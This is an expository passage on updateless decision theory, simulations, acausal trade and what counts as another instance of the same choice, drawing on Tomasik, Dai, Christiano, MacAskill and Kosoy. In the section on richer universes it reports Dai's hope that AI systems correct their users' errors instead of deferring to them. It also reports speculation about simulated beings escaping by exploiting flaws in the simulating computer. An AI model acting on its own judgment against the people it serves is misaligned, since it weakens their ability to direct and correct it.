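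Tomasik agrees that F is very hard to predict, and says it might be close to 100% or below 10^−15. But the cancellation works only if F does not fall as T rises. Suppose that civilisations simulate their past only for research and learn all they want from a million simulations. A civilisation with a trillion times as much computing power would still run only a million, so short-run help would be worth no more than before, while the far future would be worth a trillion times as much. The same condition applied to the passer-by, whose instances could offset the stranger's growing number only if their density stayed the same.

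Tomasik answers that some civilisations would probably value simulations of the past for their own sake and keep running more of them. F is then at least the share of all computing power that such civilisations hold, multiplied by the share of their computing power that they use for these simulations. He guesses that this product is no smaller than about 10^−15 or 10^−20. If he is right and g is 10, the far future would be at most about 10^16 or 10^21 times as important as the short run, a limit so high that it would rarely change anyone's decision.

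Long-lived simulations would also be a reason to focus on the far future, since copies inside them could shape what happens there. However, a civilisation can't simulate more life than its computers can support. Even if it ran nothing but simulations of futures like its own, counting them would at most roughly double gT. Tomasik also expects long simulations to contain shorter ones, and most of the copies might live in those.

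### What the copies can do

The value of short-run help in each copy, s, is also uncertain. Some simulations might include only one person or a single party, with scenery in place of the rest of the world. With the same computing power, a civilisation could run about 7 billion times as many simulations of one person as of the whole human population of 2016. But the person in such a simulation has nobody else to help. Reducing y increases the number of copies and reduces s, so an altruist gains nothing from these extra copies. Tomasik doubts that such simulations are common, because it is hard to fake friends and relatives convincingly without simulating them, and their friends in turn.

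His main example of short-run help is replacing grass lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer in them. If small animals take too much computation to simulate, there may be perhaps 5 or 20 times as many simulations without them as with them, and the gravel does no good in simulations without insects. If simulations do include small animals, the problem is that having fewer of them reduces the computation each simulation needs, so the simulators might run more simulations.

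In an extreme case that Tomasik works out, each simulation starts with 10,000 years of wild-animal life for every year of human life. People then reduce the number of wild animals by 90%, leaving 1,000 years of animal life per human year. If the simulators always use the same computing power and devote all of it to sentient life, they can now run 10,001/1,001, or about 9.991, times as many simulations. Together these contain 9,991 years of animal life for every 10,000 before, so the policy has reduced the total by less than 0.1%. The simulators would not run the extra simulations if they needed only a fixed number, but in that case F also falls as the future grows.

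Weighting people by how easy they are to locate, as UDASSA does, may reduce the importance of simulated copies, because finding one particular simulation among trillions takes a longer program than finding the original planet. Tomasik replies that most inhabitants of the far future would be just as hard to find, so the weighting reduces the importance of both groups, and he can't say which it reduces more. Someone who thinks duplicates add little value has a clearer reason to favour the far future, which would contain a greater variety of minds than repeated simulations of the same century.

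### Trading influence between small and large universes

Dai starts from a similar picture of a vast reality in which one choice has effects in many places, but reaches a very different conclusion about where to look for value. Dai's first step was a 2014 argument about "astronomical waste", Bostrom's term for the value lost while the universe's resources go unused.

Physicists once thought the universe might support unlimited computation. According to Dai, the best current guess is a limit of about 10^120 operations. Suppose two people, Tom and Eve, had earlier given a probability of 1/2 to that limit and 1/2 to a universe that could support at least 3↑↑↑3 operations. Tom wants as much total welfare as possible. Eve cares only about herself, and mostly about the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he has, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that Eve will give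 Tom $100,000 if it is large.

Eve's expected gain is half of $1 million minus half of $100,000, or $450,000. Tom loses the same amount of money on average, but he gains by his own values if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one. It does if he values welfare in proportion to the number of lives. Once they learn that the universe is small, Tom has to pay.

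Dai then applies the bargain to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that such a person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do. Delegates who care about astronomical waste would gladly have traded their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. If they had made that deal, other delegates would now be in control in a universe limited to 10^120 operations, so the person should stop worrying about astronomical waste, at least on the scale possible here.

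No such deal took place, but an updateless agent may act as though it had, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging even after losing the coin toss. Dai was not convinced, because the conclusion was counterintuitive, UDT might be wrong, and nobody knew exactly what its mathematics implied for humans. Dai also still seemed to care about the waste, even when imagining being certain that the universe was small. But ruling out trades between the theories also has a drawback, because a person might then choose an option that is worse than another by every one of their moral theories.

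A commenter questioned whether a person could keep both sides of the bargain. In a large universe, the deal might require years of extreme sacrifice for the sake of the distant future, and people who try to live like that often become less productive. If they can't deliver in the large universe, they aren't entitled to be released from their concerns in the small one. The commenter added that an ordinary philanthropist who learned that the universe was large would give more to long-run causes even without the bargain, just because those causes had become better value.

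A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later extended the idea from large universes to powerful people. Someone might be torn between a moral theory of personal rules, under which everyone's conduct matters equally, and one that adds up consequences. If influence follows a particular long-tailed distribution, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters under the first theory but only about 38% under the second. Both theories could gain from a compromise in which ordinary people follow the rules and leaders maximise total welfare. Similarly, a theory that adds up consequences might trade all its influence in finite universes for control in infinite ones.

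### Influence over richer universes

Someone who rejects the 2014 argument may still be disappointed by a universe that can support only 10^120 operations. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) suggests looking for value outside it. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposes, many simulations of our universe are probably running in universes with far greater resources. Our decisions might affect what happens in those larger universes.

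Dai lists several ways this could happen. The inhabitants of a simulation might find a flaw in the computer running it or in the psychology of the simulators. The simulators might also let them out for moral reasons, or because they wanted someone to talk to. The inhabitants of a richer universe might also work out what people here would decide by reasoning about them, without simulating our universe step by step. The richer universe might even contain a device that solves the halting problem, and the answers to some questions put to it could depend on decisions made here.

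Bostrom's argument mainly concerned descendants who simulate their own ancestors in a universe much like ours. Tomasik relies on the same kind of simulation and treats the copies inside as unable to affect much outside it. He considers whether the copies could help their simulators by making discoveries, but thinks this possibility is weak. Simulators who wanted knowledge would have better ways to get it than creating worlds full of primates, and any one simulation among many would contribute little. It is also unclear whether people should want to help simulators whose values might conflict with their own.

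Dai would leave this to a future superintelligence descended from humanity, which would use some of the universe's resources to search for richer universes it could influence, and would work out whether and how to influence them. Mistakes would be easy to make and impossible to detect by experiment, so Dai's practical advice is to improve civilisation's ability to reason about philosophy. Dai sees the arrival of advanced AI as the best opportunity to do this, and wants AI systems' philosophical ability to keep up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors instead of deferring to them.

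*Beyond Astronomical Waste* also discusses whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. Dai is unsure. A solution to the mugging might show that people shouldn't try to leave their simulation either, but the two cases don't seem similar enough to make this very likely. The proposal is also to reach a position from which people could find out definitively what the right choice is, rather than to pay the mugger.

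This is a good answer for present decisions, since better reasoning is useful whether or not richer universes exist, but it doesn't show that those universes should dominate the eventual decision. A universe with enormous resources could run an enormous number of short-lived simulations of worlds like ours. If these take up a fixed share of its resources, short-run help also grows with the size of the richer universe, and that size cancels out of the comparison just as T did. The escape plan also works only in simulations that last until their inhabitants have built a superintelligence, and Tomasik expects only a small minority to last that long. The comparison then depends on how large a share of the richer universe the people in those simulations could influence, and Dai doesn't estimate that share.

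### Christiano's objections

In the comments, Christiano doubted that influence over richer universes was worth orders of magnitude more than influence over this one. Someone who gives universes weights that add up to a finite total has no obvious reason to give nearly all of that total to larger universes. Another commenter argued that, under such a weighting, our universe may already have much more than 1/3↑↑↑3 of the total, in which case there can't be 3↑↑↑3 times as much to gain elsewhere.

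Dai replied that a universe's value under a finite weighting depends on how densely valuable things fill it. If ours can support only 10^120 operations, more than 99% of it will be empty of value under many reasonable weightings of space and time. A richer universe could have much less empty space. Christiano answered that some weightings don't use locations at all, and that in a sparse universe those weightings would contribute most of the value.

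Christiano also thought that Dai's way of combining moral theories might contain an error. Suppose a person gives 10% probability to a theory on which the large and small universes are equally valuable, and 90% to one on which the large universe is worth 1,000 times as much. If the small universe's value is set at 1, the large one is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 900. If the large universe's value is set at 1, the small one is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.1, so the large one is worth only about 10 times as much. The answer depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, a difficulty philosophers call the two-envelopes problem. Christiano held that a 10% chance of equality should rule out valuing the large universe at 100 times the small one.

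Dai preferred to keep the theories separate, as delegates in a parliament, and proposed a thought experiment in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations and we cannot influence any other universe. Dai thought that more than 80% of the delegates who care about astronomical waste would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. Christiano might have said 50% or 60%. They disagreed less about the value of large universes than about what follows from it. Christiano pointed out that richer universes seem much harder to influence, except by trade, and that the minority of delegates who care about this universe is large enough to stop the others from dominating.

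Trade might make the disagreement irrelevant. People who control resources here could use them as people elsewhere would like, if those people did the same in return. In a perfect market, the value of a galaxy would then depend on its price and not on its owner's tastes, much as a person decides how many hours to work based on what the work will sell for, not on whether they would enjoy owning the product. Someone who cares only about richer universes would still want to protect this one's resources to trade with. Dai replied that most people who thought about the far future had never considered such trade, and that the post was comparing richer universes with what those people had in mind, creating worthwhile lives in this one.

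### Universes that specialise

*Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, extends the idea of trade by arguing that if people in different universes cooperate successfully, each universe will mostly produce whatever it is comparatively best at producing. Suppose our universe's resources could make 10 widgets or 100 diamonds, and another universe's could make 100 widgets or 10 diamonds. People here want widgets and people there want diamonds. If both groups make what they want themselves, each gets 10, but if both make what the other group wants, each gets 100.

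Nothing can travel between the universes, not even a message, so only parties that care about what happens in places they will never see can benefit. Each would have to simulate the other to predict what it values and whether it cooperates, and then act on that prediction. This kind of exchange is called acausal trade.

The post mentions bargains like the one between Tom and Eve, in which a person gets more power in the futures where more is at stake for their values. It also suggests that universes which are neither huge nor especially productive might specialise in satisfying any people who want a particular small structure to exist in as many universes as possible, or a whole small universe arranged in a certain way. On this view, a universe of 10^120 operations could be valuable to its inhabitants even if they care only about what happens in far larger ones.

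The writer asked several people who work on the subject for their reactions. Anthony DiGiovanni had the impression that they already accepted the thesis as a starting point. Emery Cooper agreed that universes with different physical laws might specialise a great deal, but also expected a large role for compromise goods that satisfy several sets of values. The writer concedes that the comparison with a market is imperfect, because comparative advantage might not matter if everyone maximised one combined set of values.

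Commenters were more sceptical. One asked how anyone could know that the other universes existed, and the writer declined to argue the point. Another objected that nothing done here can cause other universes to produce more, so a person who makes fewer widgets just has fewer widgets. A causal agent in the example with two separate rooms keeps its $10 for the same reason.

The writer answered with Newcomb's problem. A decision procedure's output determines both what a person does and what a good predictor expects, so others will have cooperated with someone who cooperates. In the two-room case, UDT needed no predictor because identical agents had to make the same choice. The widget-lover and the diamond-lover want different things and may reason differently, so unless their choices are linked in some other way, the trade depends on each correctly predicting the other from a separate universe.

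## What counts as another instance of the same choice

In the calculations for the passer-by, everyone who heard the stranger's story, one person in a million, was assumed to face the same choice. But no two of these people have the same memories, and few of them think in exactly the same way. If only perfect duplicates count as instances, almost none of these people do, but a rule loose enough to include everyone who reasons along similar lines might also include people on other planets who have never heard of UDT.

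### Finding the instances

In the easy version of UDT, each possible world comes with a list of the places where the agent chooses. The forgetful driver knows that there are two exits, and the agents in separate rooms know that there are two rooms. Such a problem is a one-player game, and the agent only has to find the best strategy.

In the hard version, the agent receives a description of a whole universe and no list. The universe might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The grid contains several computers of different designs, all running the agent's program. The agent has to find these computers and work out how the history of the grid depends on its own output. Physical causation may not help, because some cellular automata run backwards as easily as forwards.

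One approach is to give the program a copy of its own source code and let it prove theorems such as "if this program outputs A, the result is worth 10". But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. If that output is A, then "this program outputs B" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. An agent that could prove it would choose A could therefore also prove both that choosing B leads to the best possible result and that it leads to the worst.

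Philosophers call a supposition that could not be true a counterpossible. As Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, needs an account of counterpossibles, and its developers admit that they lack a satisfactory one. Wolfgang Schwarz asks why they need one. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses B. That is true of some possible agents, so it is not a counterpossible, but the agent still has to decide who else is of the same kind.

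Limited computing power makes the hard version harder. A real agent can't simulate a universe from beginning to end to see where its program appears, so it has to choose while unsure about the results of many computations, including those that would locate its instances.

### Three rules for sameness

The strictest rule counts only places with an identical physical state. An atom-for-atom duplicate of the passer-by on an identical street is an instance, but one extra freckle would rule it out. By Tegmark's crude estimate, exact duplicates are so far apart that a universe of a few hundred Hubble spheres would almost certainly contain only one instance of any human choice.

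Dai's original version of UDT uses a looser rule that requires the same computation on the same input. A laptop and a mainframe running the same program on the same data produce the same output, although they have little physical structure in common. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) states the corresponding principle for functional decision theory. It treats an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm and holds that if the algorithm's output were different, every instance would act differently.

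This rule ignores freckles, so it gives more instances than the first rule, but the number depends on how much the input contains. Dai's input includes all of a person's memories, so a passer-by who had porridge for breakfast and one who had toast receive different inputs. This difference matters less in UDT1.1, which chooses one mapping from inputs to outputs that covers both. But both people must still run the same program, and probably no two human brains run exactly the same one.

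Sometimes the recommended choice depends on what the input contains. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that burns the agent to death, and taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying that the simulation took the right box. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory recommends taking the left box.

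A commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it had a different input, so it is not an instance of the choice facing someone who sees a bomb, and UDT takes the right box too. If it saw the bomb, it is an instance, and a policy of taking the left box means there will be no bomb unless the predictor makes a mistake. If a life is valued at $10 million, that policy costs 10^−17 of a dollar on average, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100.

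Under the loosest rule, another person's choice counts as an instance of yours if your decision procedures are similar enough for the choices to be correlated. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people learn from identical letters that they think alike about strange decisions. Each can reply "C", which gives every other player $2, or "D", which gives the player who chose it $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Oesterheld thinks they should all reply "C", because one player's choice is evidence of what the others will do.

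By this rule, the passer-by's instances might include most people who think carefully about strangers' offers, and perhaps some aliens. But each counts only in part, depending on how closely their choice is linked to the passer-by's.

### Describing the passer-by more finely

The three rules can give numbers of instances that differ by many orders of magnitude, yet this usually makes no difference to whether the passer-by should pay. Suppose that only a fraction f of the people who hear the story share the passer-by's exact state. The number of false offers that reach an instance is then f times what it was. If genuine strangers pay no attention to the details that distinguish this state, the chance that a genuine offer reaches an instance is also f times what it was. With d, p, u, v and S as before, refusing is worth

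fdSu

and paying is worth

fpSv,

so f cancels just as S did.

In the universe of 10^12 people, refusing was worth $5 million and paying was worth ten cents. If only one in a thousand of those who hear the story counts as an instance, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth a hundredth of a cent, so refusing is still worth 50 million times as much. The value of paying falls because a genuine stranger will probably approach someone who is not an instance, in which case the passer-by's policy doesn't affect the result.

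The ratio stays the same even if the passer-by almost certainly has no duplicates. With f at one in a billion, the expected number of instances is 0.001, refusing is worth $0.005, and paying is worth $10^−10. A UDT agent uses these figures even after it learns that it exists, because it judges policies by its prior. The case for refusing therefore depends on the assumption that a genuine stranger is no more likely than a false one to pick out someone in this particular state, not on the existence of literal copies. That assumption may fail for people whom a very short program can describe.

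It also fails if the state includes evidence that the offer is genuine. Suppose the passer-by dreamt about the stranger the night before. Perhaps one in 100,000 people approached by false strangers has had such a dream, compared with one in ten approached by genuine strangers. Counting only people who had the dream divides the number of false offers by 100,000 but the chance of a genuine offer by only ten. The advantage of refusing falls by a factor of 10,000, from 50 million to 5,000. Bayesian updating on the dream would have the same effect, so a more detailed description changes the comparison only through the evidence it contains.

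The choice of rule matters more to arguments that rely on repetition. In the better of the two gambles on Barber's planets, 4 × 10^16 instances were enough to make gambling almost certain to save more lives than playing safe. If only one planet in a thousand has a god who counts as an instance, reaching that number takes 4 × 10^19 planets. The rule also matters when instances can help one another, as they can in Hofstadter's game.

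### Whether there is a fact about what a machine computes

The second rule assumes that some fact determines which computation a physical object is running. MacAskill doubts this, and asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. Nothing inside the machines determines which algorithm the second one runs. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the second calculator adds numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, it runs the same algorithm as the first in different notation.

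The same doubt applies to a predictor's simulation, or to a distant copy of the passer-by. MacAskill argues that whether either one runs the same algorithm as the agent depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. Most accounts of physical computation also rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Since there are many such mappings, a single object may run a great many computations at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's decision algorithm under some mapping, the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined making a different choice.

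Abram Demski, who defends UDT, replied below the post that ethics already needs a rule for identifying computations, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. He agreed that a satisfactory rule must not imply that nearly every object performs nearly every computation. He also pointed to simplified models in which an agent can consider outputs it won't produce, including one that defines what is possible by what the agent can prove. Without a general rule, he suggested, one could treat the links between choices as subjective, as Bayesians treat prior probabilities, though he conceded that less indeterminacy would be better.

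The appeal to suffering shows that other theories share the problem, but not that it has a solution, and someone who thinks suffering depends on biology can reject the appeal. The calculator example has a more direct answer. Applying UDT requires knowing what would happen in each place if a calculation came out differently, not naming the algorithm that each machine runs. If 3 + 4 were 8, the first display would change from 7 to 8 and the second from −7 to −8, whatever the signs mean. MacAskill expects the difficulty to return in any account of this kind of dependence, because the account still has to explain what depends on what.

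### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) turns this idea of dependence into a mathematical test. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different for different outputs of the program. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by the worst expected result in the set. It can therefore leave a program's output completely open while it considers what physical world would go with each possible output.

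Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is the only thing that might depend on the output. If the lamp is equally likely to be on for either output, nothing shows that the universe runs the program. If the lamp is on for 1 and off for 0, the universe certainly runs it. If the lamp has a 90% chance of being on for 1 and a 30% chance for 0, the chances differ by 60 percentage points, and the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 60%.

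An agent can use the test to check whether it exists according to a given hypothesis about the universe. Kosoy gives an example in an interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent takes its own source code and supposes first that it would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, then that it would raise its right. If the hypothesis predicts different physical worlds in the two cases, then it implies that the agent exists somewhere and sees a red room.

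The links between programs and physical events are part of each hypothesis, so the agent also needs a prior over possible links. Kosoy would use a prior that favours simplicity and let the evidence narrow it down. A far-fetched link between the agent's program and the American economy would take a long description, so it would start with very little weight. This is a reasonable answer to MacAskill's worry about arbitrary mappings, although the length of a description still depends on the language it is written in.

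The theory also excludes some copies that Dai's rule would count. Kosoy and Appel think it unfair to hold an agent responsible for copies with fake memories, so the agent's choice after a given history counts only if the universe also ran the agent at every earlier step of that history. A brain assembled by random motion, complete with memories, therefore doesn't count unless the past it remembers really happened somewhere.

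This method finds instances but doesn't count them. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, but the count is less clear if they stand side by side, or if one computer processes every byte twice to guard against errors. An agent of this kind considers only whether the universe runs its program on a given input, so it treats one copy and 80 copies the same. As under Unification, the view Bostrom rejects, extra identical passers-by in identical surroundings would add nothing. The million people in the original example could still count separately, because their lives differ and the five dollars would therefore lead to different computations in each.

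The original version of the theory can establish that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the physical world may always reveal further computations. Kosoy and Appel show that the agent must then regard additional computations as harmless or good. It therefore ranks the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and if it is selfish and has several copies, it cares only about the one that is best off. An agent following this theory would not object to the threat in *Pascal's Mugging* to simulate and kill a vast number of people, since that could not be worse than never simulating them. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

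*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this requirement by assuming that the universe runs no more computations than its physical history demands. In the post's example, a universe has computed 7 × 9 if its history fits no answer except 63, because someone worked it out, or perhaps laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The revised definition allows an agent to dislike some computations, and a selfish agent with several copies to weigh their interests in many different ways. A drawback is that making a hypothesis more specific can now add possibilities that the vaguer hypothesis excluded. No one has yet proved that such agents can learn about the world reliably, or that this is the only reasonable definition.

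### Correlation and control

A causal theorist may accept any of these rules and still deny that they matter. Two choices can be correlated because they have a common cause, and changing one effect of a cause does not change the others. In the standard example, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone's decision not to smoke is evidence that they lack the lesion, but it does not remove the lesion if they have it. Similarly, a passer-by who refuses the stranger may learn that people like her are refusing elsewhere, but she saves only her own five dollars.

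MacAskill thinks causal theory can also explain why cooperation seems attractive. A causal theorist can evaluate characters as well as acts, and a person who tends to cooperate may do better in life because others notice and respond. In a single encounter, the right act may still be to defect. He holds that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to must take the better one, so an agent who sees the bomb in one box must take the other. Demski compared that agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is a good defence of judging policies by the prior, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept that standard.

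A better answer concerns the two identical agents who can each keep $10 or send the other $100. Suppose both are deterministic programs with the same input, and each assigns a 1% probability to the other sending. Under causal theory, keeping is worth $10 plus 1% of $100, or $11, and sending is worth $1. But because both agents make the same choice, an agent that sends will receive $100 and an agent that keeps will receive $10. Each agent can work this out beforehand, so an agent following causal theory compares amounts it knows it will not receive. The lesion example is different because a smoker might really not have the lesion, whereas an agent cannot keep the $10 while its duplicate sends the $100.

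The causal theorist can reply that the other agent's choice was already fixed, but in a deterministic world so was the agent's own, and few people think that makes deliberation pointless. This is a strong argument for counting the choices of exact duplicates as instances of the same choice, but a much weaker one for people who merely resemble each other, since one of them can refuse while another pays.

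### Weak links to many people

In Hofstadter's game, each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if nobody does. Let r be the amount by which one player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates. Cooperating brings in 19 × $2 × r on average and costs $5, so it is worthwhile if r exceeds about 13%. If one other player were certain to make the same choice and the rest chose independently, cooperating would bring in only $2, less than the $5 it costs.

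Much weaker links can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose an agent has 100 exact duplicates, and a trillion similar people each have a one-in-a-million higher chance of doing something if the agent does it. The agent's choice then accounts for 100 actions by duplicates and, on average, a million by similar people. If the link were one in a trillion, it would account for an average of only one action by similar people, and the duplicates would matter more. Nobody can measure such small links, and some may be negative, so the largest part of the total is also the least certain.

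The choice about the stranger's offer is less sensitive to this. If a link of strength r applies equally to everyone who hears the story, r multiplies both the money that refusing saves and the chance that a policy of paying reaches the person with a genuine offer. The comparison between paying and refusing therefore stays the same, as it did with a finer description.

MacAskill's doubts about algorithms are stronger for weak links. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, the agent should ignore this as a mere statistical regularity. But there is no sharp line between such a regularity and a real prediction, so a tiny improvement in the predictor's method could reverse the theory's advice. Demski replied that every theory's advice changes abruptly when one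 option becomes better than another. He also suggested that the link could be a matter of degree. If 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose, a Scot who imagines choosing differently might imagine that 10% choosing differently too.

Oesterheld argues that links between similar people justify cooperation across a vast universe. In one of his examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering can either achieve one more unit of that goal or provide 100 units of what agents with other values want. An agent elsewhere who cares about art faces the same choice in reverse. As with the widgets and diamonds, both do better if each helps the other.

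However, an agent who chooses to help others also has evidence that agents with its own values will do the same, each giving up a unit. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. Suppose there are very many agents of both kinds, in equal numbers. On Oesterheld's figures, helping is then worthwhile only if the correlation with agents who have different values is at least a hundredth as strong as the correlation with agents who have the same values. This objection has less force in the passer-by's case, because the passer-by aims to save strangers and the choices that matter are those of people who share that aim.

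*Functional Decision Theory*, a June 2026 post, argues that there is no possible answer to whether a change in one person's algorithm would change that of a brother or an almost exact copy, because the question is about what would follow from a mathematical impossibility. The post applies the same argument to two successive versions of the AI model Claude.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid impossible suppositions by treating the link as a matter of evidence. Most theories of learning place an agent's own policy outside the world it predicts. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can learn about others from their own actions. Earlier work on cooperation between similar agents often assumed that the agents could read each other's source code, or gave them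 a single similarity score. Meulemans and colleagues define similarity as the information that two agents' policies share, which one can measure by how much shorter a joint description of the policies is than two separate ones.

The question of sameness is connected to the prior, because adding an exact copy of an agent to a description takes only a few bits, as it did for copies of a universe. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives the copy far more weight than any particular unrelated agent of the same complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior always starts out expecting its own policy and its surroundings to share some information. It can then cooperate with a twin without being told that the twin is a copy.

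They also prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about how others' choices relate to its own. Those beliefs are guaranteed to match the real similarities only under further conditions. The agents also revise their beliefs as they learn, so the theory describes evidential reasoning rather than UDT. Once the evidence ruled out a world, these agents would stop counting similar agents in it, whereas an updateless agent would keep counting them.
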